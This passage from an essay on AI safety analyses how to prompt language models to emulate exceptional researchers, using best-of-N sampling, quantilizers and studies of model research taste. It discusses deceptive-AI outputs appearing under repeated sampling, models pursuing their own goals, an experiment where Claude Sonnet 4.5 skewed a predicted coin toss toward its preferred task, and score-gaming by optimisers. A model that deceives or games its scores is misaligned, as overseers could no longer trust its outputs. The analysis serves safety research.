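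Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, and in these the persona's expertise mattered even less. Every persona, whatever its field, raised the models' scores in reasoning, coding and science. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra text in the prompt led the models to reason more. Since leading models now reason at length before they answer, a gain from naming a great researcher may have little to do with who she is.

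These experiments are only indirect evidence about choosing problems. Developers train assistants to answer exam questions correctly, so the default answer is probably close to the best the model can give, and adding a persona can improve it only a little. The default answer to "what should we work on next?" may be much further from the model's best. The models in these tests are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

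Studies of idea generation are closer to the task. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, reports that telling a model to act as a scientist can significantly raise its originality on psychological tests of creativity. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared famous and ordinary personas. GPT-4o proposed ten fitness products per session, in 99 sessions without a persona, 99 with the name of a creative fitness entrepreneur, and 99 with a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician. Ninety-nine human participants also proposed ten products each.

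Deng and colleagues sorted every idea by industry context, psychological need and type of product, then counted the distinct combinations:

| Who generated the ideas | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|
| Model without a persona | 89 |
| Model with creative entrepreneurs | 164 |
| Model with ordinary people | 208 |
| Human participants | 208 |

Deng and colleagues argue that a persona is a "sampling cue", which moves the model to a different part of what it has learned, rather than a way to give the model some of the described person's creativity. If personas did give it that creativity, one might expect the entrepreneurs to have done best. Famous entrepreneurs resemble one another and often appear in the same texts, so their names move the model to similar parts of what it has learned. The difference was smaller in the newer gpt-5.6-sol, partly because the entrepreneurs' ideas became more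 varied.

The experiment measured the variety of the ideas, not their quality, so the entrepreneurs' ideas may have been better on average. For research problems, though, it suggests an easy improvement, which is to generate candidates with many ordinary personas and use the exceptional researcher only to choose among them. The prompt would then also include the rejected options, which published papers rarely do.

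### Chess models that receive the player's rating

Chess allows a cleaner test because players have skill ratings and a computer can check the quality of each move. The usual rating, Elo, runs from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals. If conditioning on a better author produces better choices, a model that predicts human moves should play better when its input gives the player a higher rating.

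That does not happen automatically. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a language model trained on chess games and writing about chess. The quality of the model's moves hardly changed with the rating in the prompt, which suggests that it had learned to play like an average of all the players. Wording may also matter. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), the prompts that worked best called the model a "chess grandmaster" and restricted it to a list of legal moves. They did better than a game header that named the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, as White, though the prompts differed in other ways too.

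Models that receive a player's rating as a separate input can use it well. Maia-2 predicts human chess moves from the position and one of 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating but the best move at higher ones. They wanted to know whether the model lacks information about the position when it predicts a weak player, or has it but doesn't use it.

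Jiao and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in Maia-2's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. For players rated below 1200, this raised the share of positions in which the model chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. The internal state already contained the information, and the rating had changed how the model used it.

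This supports the proposal's central idea. If an ordinary prompt makes a language model predict an ordinary researcher, the model may fail to use information it has that would support a better choice. However, Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already got right at high ratings and used those answers to retrain the final layer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover its own best performance, but not that a higher rating can produce good moves from a model that has never learned to find them.

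Research also has nothing like a rating printed on every game. Even in chess, very strong players are rare enough to cause difficulties. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a model called Allie, whose designers had too few games at each exact rating to treat every rating separately. They had the model learn one vector for weak play and one for strong play, and mixed the two. For a player with rating k,

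e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

The vector for a player rated 2500, better than 99.6% of players on the chess website Lichess, is 20% the weak vector and 80% the strong one. This works because ratings have a meaningful scale and every game has a label. A language model has to infer an author's taste from prizes, reputation and style, and may never see an example that reliably separates the 99th percentile from the 99.9th.

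Strong researchers may also be harder to predict than strong chess players. *UniMaia* (2026), which steers a chess model with plain-language descriptions of the players, reports that predictions generally become more accurate as ratings rise, because stronger players are more consistent. Strong players often agree on the best move, while eminent researchers often disagree about the best problem, partly because they have different goals.

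*Transcendence* (2024) trained models only on chess games by players below a certain rating and found that a model can outplay all of them. If the model always plays the most probable move, its choice works like a vote among the possible authors, and their mistakes tend to cancel out. This helps when most players would find the good move and the rest would err in different ways. It would help much less with an exceptional choice of research problem, because most researchers would not have made that choice and a vote would usually reject it.

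### The objection that assistants are no longer predictors

This assumes that the model is predicting a document, but most people use post-trained models. If a user types "answer as this mathematician", such a model will probably respond as an assistant playing a part. It then gives nearly all the weight to the assistant as the author, and the mathematician appears only as the assistant portrays her. A real mathematician might call all the options dull and decline to choose, whereas an assistant trained to be helpful will probably choose one and explain why in a well-organised list.

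Hubinger and colleagues take this objection seriously, but they consider it plausible that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewards the answers that people prefer, only has the same effect as adding evidence to every prompt. They cite a mathematical result in favour of this view. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the reward for a text is r and the strength of the penalty is β, the ideal result is

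new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r / β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. A stronger penalty, set by a larger β, keeps the trained model closer to the original. If one answer's reward is two points higher than another's, training multiplies its relative probability by about 7.4 when β is 1 and by about 1.6 when β is 4.

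Real training does not fully achieve this ideal. Hubinger and colleagues note that post-trained models often settle on one type of answer and neglect others that would earn the same reward. Deng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They took the first idea from each of ten sessions without a persona and counted how many of their 28 categories those ideas covered. The average was 14.3 for humans, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for gpt-5.6-sol. If the newer model's default is that narrow, asking it repeatedly for the best research problem may produce nearly the same answer every time, which a user could mistake for confidence. Training might also change a model more fundamentally. The model could start using the machinery that predicts people with goals to pursue a goal of its own, and then no prompt would make it a predictor again.

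Marks and colleagues argue instead that a model learns to simulate many characters during its original training, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The Assistant is therefore a predicted author too. As evidence, they note that post-trained models largely reuse internal features from before post-training, including those that represent the traits of people in ordinary text. These models also still behave much like predictors outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the markers of a conversation, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file.

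If this is right, a model asked to answer as a mathematician predicts how the Assistant would play a mathematician. This doesn't necessarily make the answer worse, because an Assistant that plays the part skilfully and faithfully could give the same answer as a direct prediction of the mathematician. But the Assistant can also distort the part. Marks and colleagues describe both possibilities and leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains.

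They also report an experiment that counts against treating post-trained models as pure predictors. They wrote an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a harmful one that it tends to avoid. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences, which affected the prediction about the coin, could also affect a prediction about which problem a mathematician would choose. That effect would be much harder to notice because nobody knows the right probabilities.

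*Base models*, which have had no post-training, avoid this distortion and are most directly described by the sum over authors, but they are harder to use. Hubinger and colleagues found that davinci, an early base model, produced a lot of repetition and memorised text when they always took the most probable token. Base models also do not tend to give their best answer. Marks and colleagues observe that a base model may be able to write excellent code but often writes worse code, because that is what usually comes next in such a file. If a prompt fits one great researcher and a hundred ordinary ones equally well, a base model will usually continue it as one of the ordinary ones.

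## How high quality can go while a human could still be the author

A better prompt can get the model to predict great researchers instead of ordinary ones, but the proposal goes no further than the "max human" level, or *human ceiling*. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that without careful prompts, safety might break down as soon as a request exceeds what a median human would do. As a rough guide, they suggest that a task is within the ceiling if a group of highly capable people could accomplish it under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years.

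That is a generous limit for choosing a research problem. In five years, a group could read everything relevant, talk to the people whose earlier attempts failed and run pilot experiments on a dozen candidates before committing to one. Few real choices get nearly that much effort. But Hubinger and colleagues offer the approach only as a temporary solution, because models may eventually do things that no group of people could. They hope that the first models able to transform society will fall below the limit, and that people can use those models to work out how to make the next ones safe.

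### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues advise users never to ask for more than the model can deliver. An excessive request often gets the model's best work, but a more modest one would too, and the excess only makes the model more likely to predict an AI author. To find the right level, they suggest listing prompts from most to least likely, measuring how quality changes down the list, and stopping when it no longer improves.

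For research problems, the list might describe, in order, a competent researcher, a professor with several successful projects, one of the ten most respected people in the field, the best researcher of her generation, and a group of such people with five years to decide. Suppose experts give the resulting proposals average scores of 5.0, 5.8, 6.2, 6.2 and 6.1 out of ten. The third prompt is then the best choice, because the later ones describe rarer authors without improving the proposals.

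Real scores would be noisier. Suppose the experts score 50 proposals from each prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 within each set. A prompt that is truly better by 0.1 points would get the lower average about 31% of the time, so the user might stop too early. A prompt that is no better would get the higher average half the time, so the user might also go too far. Since going too far carries the safety risk, it makes sense to move down the list only when the improvement is clear.

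Scores may also level off because the judges can't tell a good proposal from an excellent one, even though the model can still improve. And if the model is more capable than any human, scores may keep rising past the best a human could do. The procedure finds the limit of what the model can usefully produce, so the user needs a separate reason to believe that a person could have written what each prompt requests.

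### How much a rarer author adds

Even a model with no limits of its own would probably improve more slowly further down the list, because exceptional people become rare much faster than they become better. Suppose that taste follows a bell curve, and let M_N be the expected taste of the best of N researchers, in standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which uses the same quantity to study selection among a model's outputs, gives the standard limit

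M_N ≤ √(2 ln N).

Doubling this limit requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The exact values are somewhat lower than the limit but rise in a similar way. The last column below converts them to multiples of the median, using the AI Futures Project's figure of 3.7 for the 99.9th percentile:

| Number of researchers | Expected taste of the best one, in standard deviations above the mean | Taste at that level, compared with the median |
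|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 times |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 times |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.1 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 7.8 times |

Going from the best of 100 to the best of 1,000 adds about 0.7 standard deviations, and the next factor of ten adds about 0.6. Whether extreme rarity is still worth aiming for depends on how taste turns into results. On the AI Futures Project's scale, each of these steps adds an amount roughly equal to the median, so the absolute gain does not shrink, although the percentage gain falls from 36% to 30%. The lower rows also extrapolate from a guess about the 99.9th percentile to far rarer people, and nobody knows whether the bell curve continues that far.

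### A great researcher's typical choice, her best choice and a group's choice

"The best that a human could do" might mean what the best researcher usually chooses, the best choice she ever makes, or the choice that a group of such researchers would reach together. These can differ greatly in quality, as they did for Mitchison, whose best choice was his switch to single microtubules.

Suppose the quality of a choice is the sum of the researcher's taste and a part that varies from one occasion to the next, each with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher with the best taste out of 1,000 then typically makes choices 3.2 above average, and the best of ten such choices should reach about 4.7. If ten researchers as good as her each suggest ten problems, the best of the 100 should reach about 5.7, but the group benefits only if it can recognise it. A problem picked at random from the 100 would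 average 3.2.

The definition of the human ceiling covers any conceivable human or group, so it allows all of these choices. But a predictor favors probable text. If one in ten of a great researcher's choices is brilliant, a document containing one brilliant choice is unremarkable, but the probability of five in a row in a project history is only one in 100,000 if the choices are independent. In a long project, her typical choice is therefore the safer standard, and a prompt can ask for her best work only occasionally.

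*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum essay, describes a similar difference between taking one answer and many. A single answer to a prompt about an extremely capable person, such as a biologist, can reach the top of normal human performance. Among many answers, the user may also find one that the same biologist would give "on their best day", or one from a biologist more capable than any now alive.

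A group's choice is harder to obtain through a prompt. Groups usually record their decisions in committee reports, which often contain compromises, so a model may predict a compromise rather than the best idea anyone in the group had. Much of a real group's advantage would also come from pilot experiments, whose results a model might have to invent.

### Human work done with AI

The limit of human authorship was simpler to apply when few researchers used AI. Hubinger and colleagues say they would restrict models to predicting "(augmented) humans", which leaves open how much help a person can have and still count as the author.

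A researcher might ask an AI system for 50 possible problems, study them for a month and choose one. The choice is hers, though some of its quality came from the system. If she instead accepts the system's first suggestion and writes the proposal herself, the document may look the same. A model trained on both documents learns that text under a human name can contain a choice made by an AI. The best work under human names could then keep improving as AI systems do, so the quality a model could attribute to a human author would no longer have a fixed limit.

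The ceiling is meant to guard against unknown aims guiding the text, which suggests a stricter definition of human authorship, based on who made the choices rather than who typed the words. A human author could then use AI to find papers or check calculations, but not to select the problem. A prompt can make such an author more likely by dating the document before AI tools were common. But the predicted researcher would know nothing of later results, which is a serious drawback in a fast-moving field.

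### Sampling many proposals

A user can also get unusually good work without describing an unusual author. *Best-of-N* sampling generates N proposals from the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. As with researchers, if quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 proposals should be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average one. But the standard deviation here is among proposals from a single prompt, so the gain is small if a post-trained model gives nearly the same answer every time.

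Best-of-N returns one of N samples from the model, so it can only return a proposal that the model could have written by itself. The probability that a proposal appears among the N samples is at most N times its probability in one sample, so best-of-N can make a proposal at most N times as likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this bound in its proofs.

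On average, the change is smaller than this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a limit on the divergence between the selected outputs and the original ones, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier selection makes the outputs it returns:

divergence ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The limit is 3.6 for 100 samples and 8.2 for 10,000. It grows slowly but has no maximum, so enough sampling can take the result far from ordinary human work.

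Repeated sampling also gives rare bad outputs more chances to appear. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each run independently has a probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, a user can expect to get one after about 1/p runs. If p is one in 1,000, a batch of 100 proposals has about a 10% chance of including such an output, and a batch of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The risk would not grow this way if every run predicted the same kind of author, for example because the model is already certain that a human wrote this kind of document.

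### Why the samples need a good judge

Someone has to recognise the best proposal for any of this to help. Suppose that a judge's scores and the true quality of the proposals have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The expected quality of the selected proposal is then

expected quality = ρ × M_N.

If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the proposals' true quality, the best-scoring proposal out of 100 is about 1.25 standard deviations better than average. A perfect judge could achieve that with six proposals. With 10,000 proposals, the imperfect judge does about as well as a perfect one would with 23. Improving the judge can therefore help more than generating many more proposals.

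The formula assumes that the judge is equally informative at every level, but the highest scores may go to proposals that are merely persuasive. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies when the true value of the selected output starts to fall as N grows. Let u be a proposal's position in the judge's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let Q(u) be the average true value of proposals at that position. The expected value of best-of-N is then

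V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du.

The factor N u^(N−1) is the weight on each position in the ranking, and as N grows, more of the weight is near the top. With 100 samples, the selected proposal comes from the top 1% about 63% of the time, and with 1,000 it nearly always does.

Suppose a judge ranks research proposals, and their true value rises steadily from 0 to 1 up the ranking, except that the top 0.1% are impressive but worthless. A random proposal has an expected value of 0.50. Taking the highest-ranked of ten raises this to 0.90. The expected value peaks at 0.94 with about 31 proposals, then falls to 0.37 with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. The judge is right about 99.9% of proposals, but heavy selection almost always picks one of the worthless 0.1%. Whether judges of research ideas have a flaw like this therefore matters more than how often they are right overall.

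### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method in 2015 that limits the damage from a flawed score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a *quantilizer*, which ranks possible actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The actions come from a base distribution, which might represent what a human would be likely to do. If q is 0.1, for example, the quantilizer picks randomly from the best-scoring tenth of human-like actions.

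The safety guarantee follows from how little this changes the probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the argument formally. Let D(a) be the probability of proposal a in the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards the proposals outside the top fraction q. What remains has a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. A proposal's probability therefore becomes D(a)/q if the quantilizer keeps it and 0 if not, with something in between for a proposal exactly on the boundary. In every case,

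Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden harm from proposal a, which the score misses and which is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The last sum is the expected harm of following the base distribution. Choosing from the top 10% can therefore multiply expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. The worst case is when all the harm is among the highest-scoring proposals. A program that always chose the single highest-scoring proposal would have no such limit, because it might choose something that people almost never propose.

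Best-of-N has the same kind of bound, with N in place of 1/q, but quantilizers get a higher average score under the same bound. If scores follow a bell curve, proposals in the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages 2.51. *When to use quantilization*, a forum essay, explains that no method can beat a quantilizer if it may multiply the probability of any proposal by at most 1/q, because the highest average score comes from applying the full multiplication to the top-scoring proposals and dropping all the others.

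The best value of q depends on how much harm the base distribution contains. In the following table, scores follow a bell curve, and the average hidden harm of a proposal from the base distribution is 0.01, measured in standard deviations of the score:

| Proposals the quantilizer picks from | Average score | Greatest possible expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
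| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best, at 1.94, when the quantilizer picks from about the top 2.6%. Picking from a smaller fraction q improves the score only slightly, while the possible harm rises in proportion to 1/q. If a higher score brought little real benefit, plain imitation would give the best guarantee.

The result also depends on harm never being negative. If some human proposals have large hidden benefits that balance the hidden harm of others, a quantilizer could drop the beneficial ones and keep the harmful ones. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Research problems may be like this, because a modest-looking question sometimes leads to a discovery that no judge foresaw.

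Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, the real goal was to drive a car out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded being further to the right. Programs that maximised the score exploited it and did badly at the real goal, and the quantilizers did better in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, quantilizing clearly helped only in a game with a hopping robot, and only with the top 1%. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of human games, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

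### Where the trusted distribution comes from

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model to predict a good person and using its answers as the base distribution, so that best-of-N would approximate a quantilizer. However, the essay finds little advantage over using the model directly. Stronger selection makes the answers more capable but more dangerous, and requires many more samples. Even a correct prediction of a good and very capable human has risks, since a biologist might invent something beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics easier.

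Prompting is also a form of selection. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, argues that a prompted language model behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. If only one document in a billion begins with the prompt, prompting discards all the others and makes each remaining document a billion times as likely. The guarantee then allows a billion times the original harm, so it offers almost no protection.

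This applies to the worst case, so long prompts are not necessarily dangerous. Adding an ordinary date and a common surname can make a prompt a thousand times rarer without making a harmful author any more likely. A detail's overall rarity matters much less for the proposal than whether the detail is rare among humans but common among other possible authors.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Picking from the top 10% makes any one choice at most ten times as likely as in the base distribution, but over a project with five successive choices, it could make a particular sequence up to 100,000 times as likely. If the harm comes from the sequence as a whole, the tenfold limit on each choice gives little protection.

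### Averaging out individual mistakes

Averaging several predicted researchers improves quality without a judge. The vote among chess players in *Transcendence* gives an idea of how much. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, and so did one trained on games by players rated up to 1300. Both needed a very low *temperature*, which makes a model favour the most probable moves. At the normal temperature, an ideal model chooses each move as often as the players did, so its average result is an average of theirs and can't beat the best player's.

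Most of the improvement came from a few critical positions. Lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Training on players rated up to 1500 produced no comparable improvement. *Transcendence* suggests that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The better players' moves were also less varied. Likewise, removing the individual mistakes of good researchers might produce a very consistent good researcher but not a great one. *Transcendence* presents its results as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

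Later experiments with invented facts show how much averaging can improve accuracy under ideal conditions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text by 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. This worked because the experts made different errors, so the true answer was still the most common one.

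Real researchers share many of their errors. Suppose each researcher's estimate of a problem's value has an error with a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from a misconception common to the whole field. Averaging 100 estimates leaves a variance of 0.3 + 0.7/100, or about 0.31. The typical error falls from 1 to 0.55, and adding more researchers hardly reduces it further. An exceptional choice often depends on rejecting such a misconception, which averaging does not remove.

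Abreu and colleagues describe other ways for a model to surpass the people in its training data. It can rely on different experts for different questions, provided that experts write more about what they know. In their experiments, this produced high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts. A model might also combine facts that are spread across several experts. For example, a statistician may know of a new method, and a biologist may know of a measurement that nobody can analyse. Only someone who knows of both can see the promising problem. Perhaps no individual would have chosen it, but a group with enough time to talk could have, so it would still fall under the human ceiling.

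### Putting the desired result in the prompt

A user can state the desired result at the start and have the model fill in the choices that led to it, instead of judging proposals afterwards. *Decision Transformer* (2021) applies this approach to games. Its model learns from recorded games in which each step is labeled with its *return*, the total reward from that point to the end. A user then specifies a return, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. Similarly, a user can tell a language model that a research project won a prize and ask which problem it addressed.

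Within the range of the recorded games, the model achieves roughly the return the user requests. Achieved and requested returns were highly correlated in every task, and in some they matched almost perfectly. In a few games, such as Seaquest, asking for more than the best recorded return also worked, so a model can sometimes go beyond its examples. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that requesting a return far above any in the data asks the model to extrapolate, and that the training objective does not constrain how it responds.

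A model may respond to an unfamiliar request as it would to a familiar one. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) describes a two-step game in which a return of 2 is possible, but every recorded game from the starting position has a return of 1, and the two possible first moves appear equally often. If the model treats a request for 2 like a request for 1, it chooses between those moves at random, even though the data contain enough information to work out which is better. By analogy, a prompt for a greater discovery than any in the training data might just produce a typical good proposal in grander language.

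A high request can also favour gambling when results depend partly on chance. According to the survey, it leads the model to actions with a chance of very high returns instead of those with the best average, just as mentioning a major prize makes a long shot more likely. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the success that the prompt mentions and the result that the user wants. When the two match, conditioning on success improves choices cautiously:

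new probability of a choice ∝ old probability × probability of success given that choice.

Suppose half of researchers choose problem X, which succeeds 2% of the time, and half choose Y, which succeeds 1% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the probability that a researcher chose X from 50% to 67%. If Y succeeded 1.9% of the time, that probability would rise only to 51%. The effect is weakest when success depends mostly on luck rather than on the choice of problem. Describing an even greater success would help only if X's advantage were larger at that level. A language model could also respond to that description by predicting a different kind of author, which a model that plays Seaquest could not do.

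## How well current models judge and choose research directions

Asking a model to predict exceptional researchers is pointless if it knows too little to come close to their performance. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test what models know by having them compare research ideas, write proposals and carry out projects. Nearly all give post-trained models direct questions or tasks, and none has a model continue a great researcher's text. They are therefore better evidence of what models know than of how well predicting exceptional researchers would work.

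### Predicting which of two ideas works

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, would score better on a set of benchmarks. The methods and results came from conference papers, and the descriptions given to the models left out the results. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method appeared after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 51.9% of the pairs, even with a tool that found and summarised older papers. Other leading models of the time did about as well. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77.0%.

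The score before fine-tuning is hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, and one that always preferred the first idea would score zero. A score of 52% could come from a model that guesses but picks the same idea both times, or from one that answers consistently on 70% of the pairs and is right about three-quarters of those. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4.1 to ignore the order, among other things.

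Twenty-five researchers who work on language models judged 45 of the pairs, with five people for each pair. Their majority vote was right on about 48.9% of them and the fine-tuned system on about 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. Even when Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate researcher on each topic after seeing the answers, the humans reached only 60%. The researchers weren't chosen for an outstanding record as judges, so an exceptional researcher might do better. But if the best people are right only about 60% of the time, a model that predicted one of them faithfully would make the same mistakes, while a system that learns from outcomes could be more accurate.

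Such a system may still rely on superficial cues. Wen and colleagues tested 289 such cues, including whether an idea used more advanced mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the cue favoured the winner and 68.5% where it favoured the loser, so the cues explain only part of the performance. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which could not have been in any training data, the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to results from public leaderboards, using much smaller models.

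In all these comparisons, someone else has already chosen the goal. Predicting which method will reach it helps judge feasibility, but a researcher choosing a problem also has to decide which goals are worth reaching.

### Predicting what a field will value

*TastyBench* comes closer to that decision by testing whether models can tell which papers other researchers will build on. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models with reinforcement learning, according to how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 compared the papers two at a time, using one-paragraph summaries that left out the results. All three predicted the ranking poorly, whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which paper would gain citations faster. Gemini's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking only when Gemini could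 read whole introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results.

The test had no human comparison. Experts might do no better than the models, because every paper had at least 20 citations and the task was to distinguish good papers from better ones.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results on an easier version of the task. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, which often mention results. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7% for a model with 30 billion parameters. It reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores.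 Training also helped when both papers were by the same academic, so the model had not just learned to recognise famous laboratories. But GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training.

Tong and colleagues then trained a model to propose follow-ups to existing papers. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, a judge trained on citations compared every pair, and ideas that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge not trained on citations, the panel still preferred the trained model's ideas 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to write ideas that language models like. That would be a serious flaw if a user then had another language model choose the best of many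 proposals. Tong and colleagues relied mainly on language models to rate the ideas, and they did not test any of the ideas in experiments.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, rated work by the journal that accepted it, which is known sooner than citations. They reduced recent articles in eight social sciences to short pitches with the question and theory but no methods, results or names. Models then had to say which of four journal tiers had published each article, so guessing would score 25%.

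In management research, 11 leading models averaged 31.1%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% on the pitches where the vote was not tied. The editors were at a disadvantage, since they normally read whole papers and each pitch received only about three votes. A small 4-billion-parameter model reached 59.2% after fine-tuning on about 4,500 examples. In psychology, the best fine-tuned model reached 85.5%.

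Much of the leading models' weakness came from how they used the four tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest one. They did far better when they only had to pick which of two pitches came from the better journal, with GPT-5.2 scoring 78.7%, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Models without the fine-tuning could often pick the better pitch, but did not place the boundaries between tiers where the field does.

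Some of the fine-tuned models also depended on the wording of the pitches. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to short statements, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

### Why fine-tuning finds more than prompting

Fine-tuning on outcomes or on institutional records improved accuracy in all of these tasks, though its advantage over the best prompted model varied greatly:

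| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best model with prompting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two AI methods works better (Wen and colleagues) | 52% | 77% | about 52% |
| Which of four journal tiers published a management article (Gong and colleagues) | about 25% | 59% | 39% |
| Which of two management pitches came from the better journal (Gong and colleagues) | 76% | 84% | 79% |
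| Which of two papers has more citations (Tong and colleagues) | 70% | 83% | 82% |

Some of the improvement came from learning how to answer, for example by using all four tiers, and some probably came from learning what the question meant. Asking for the more promising idea doesn't specify what counts as promising, but thousands of labelled examples show that it means a high benchmark score or a prestigious journal. A model can learn how to answer and what the question means without learning any new science.

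Wen and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4.1 already had much of the knowledge it needed. The same 6,000 pairs raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the examples were not enough by themselves. The chess model Maia-2 is a clearer example, because retraining its final layer produced good moves that its internal state already supported.

Extra reasoning did not reliably substitute for training. GPT-5.5 identified journal tiers slightly less accurately when it reasoned at length (31.2%) than when it answered at once (32.3%). Gong and colleagues suggest that people learn this kind of judgment from examples and cannot fully put it into words, so written reasoning conveys it poorly. But reasoning does not always hurt, since Tong and colleagues' judge reasons before every answer and still learned well.

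These results are evidence against relying on a prompt alone. A description of a great researcher gives the model a few sentences about what the user wants, while fine-tuning gives it thousands of examples. Gong and colleagues tried several prompts, including one with experts' criteria for originality and usefulness, and accuracy changed only modestly. A base model continuing a convincing document by an exceptional researcher might still do better than an assistant answering a question, but these studies did not test this.

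Fine-tuned models learn from citations and journal decisions, which mostly record *population taste*, a field's average preferences among research directions. This training makes them better at predicting what the field will reward, but an exceptional researcher is valuable partly because she sometimes disagrees with her field. It may therefore be better to propose and choose problems by asking a model to predict what exceptional researchers would do, and to use a fine-tuned model only to reject methods that are unlikely to work.

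### Writing proposals from an older literature

Models may recognise good ideas without being able to produce them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a library of pre-2026 papers in four areas of computer science. It then compared the models' more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers published in those areas from January to August 2026.

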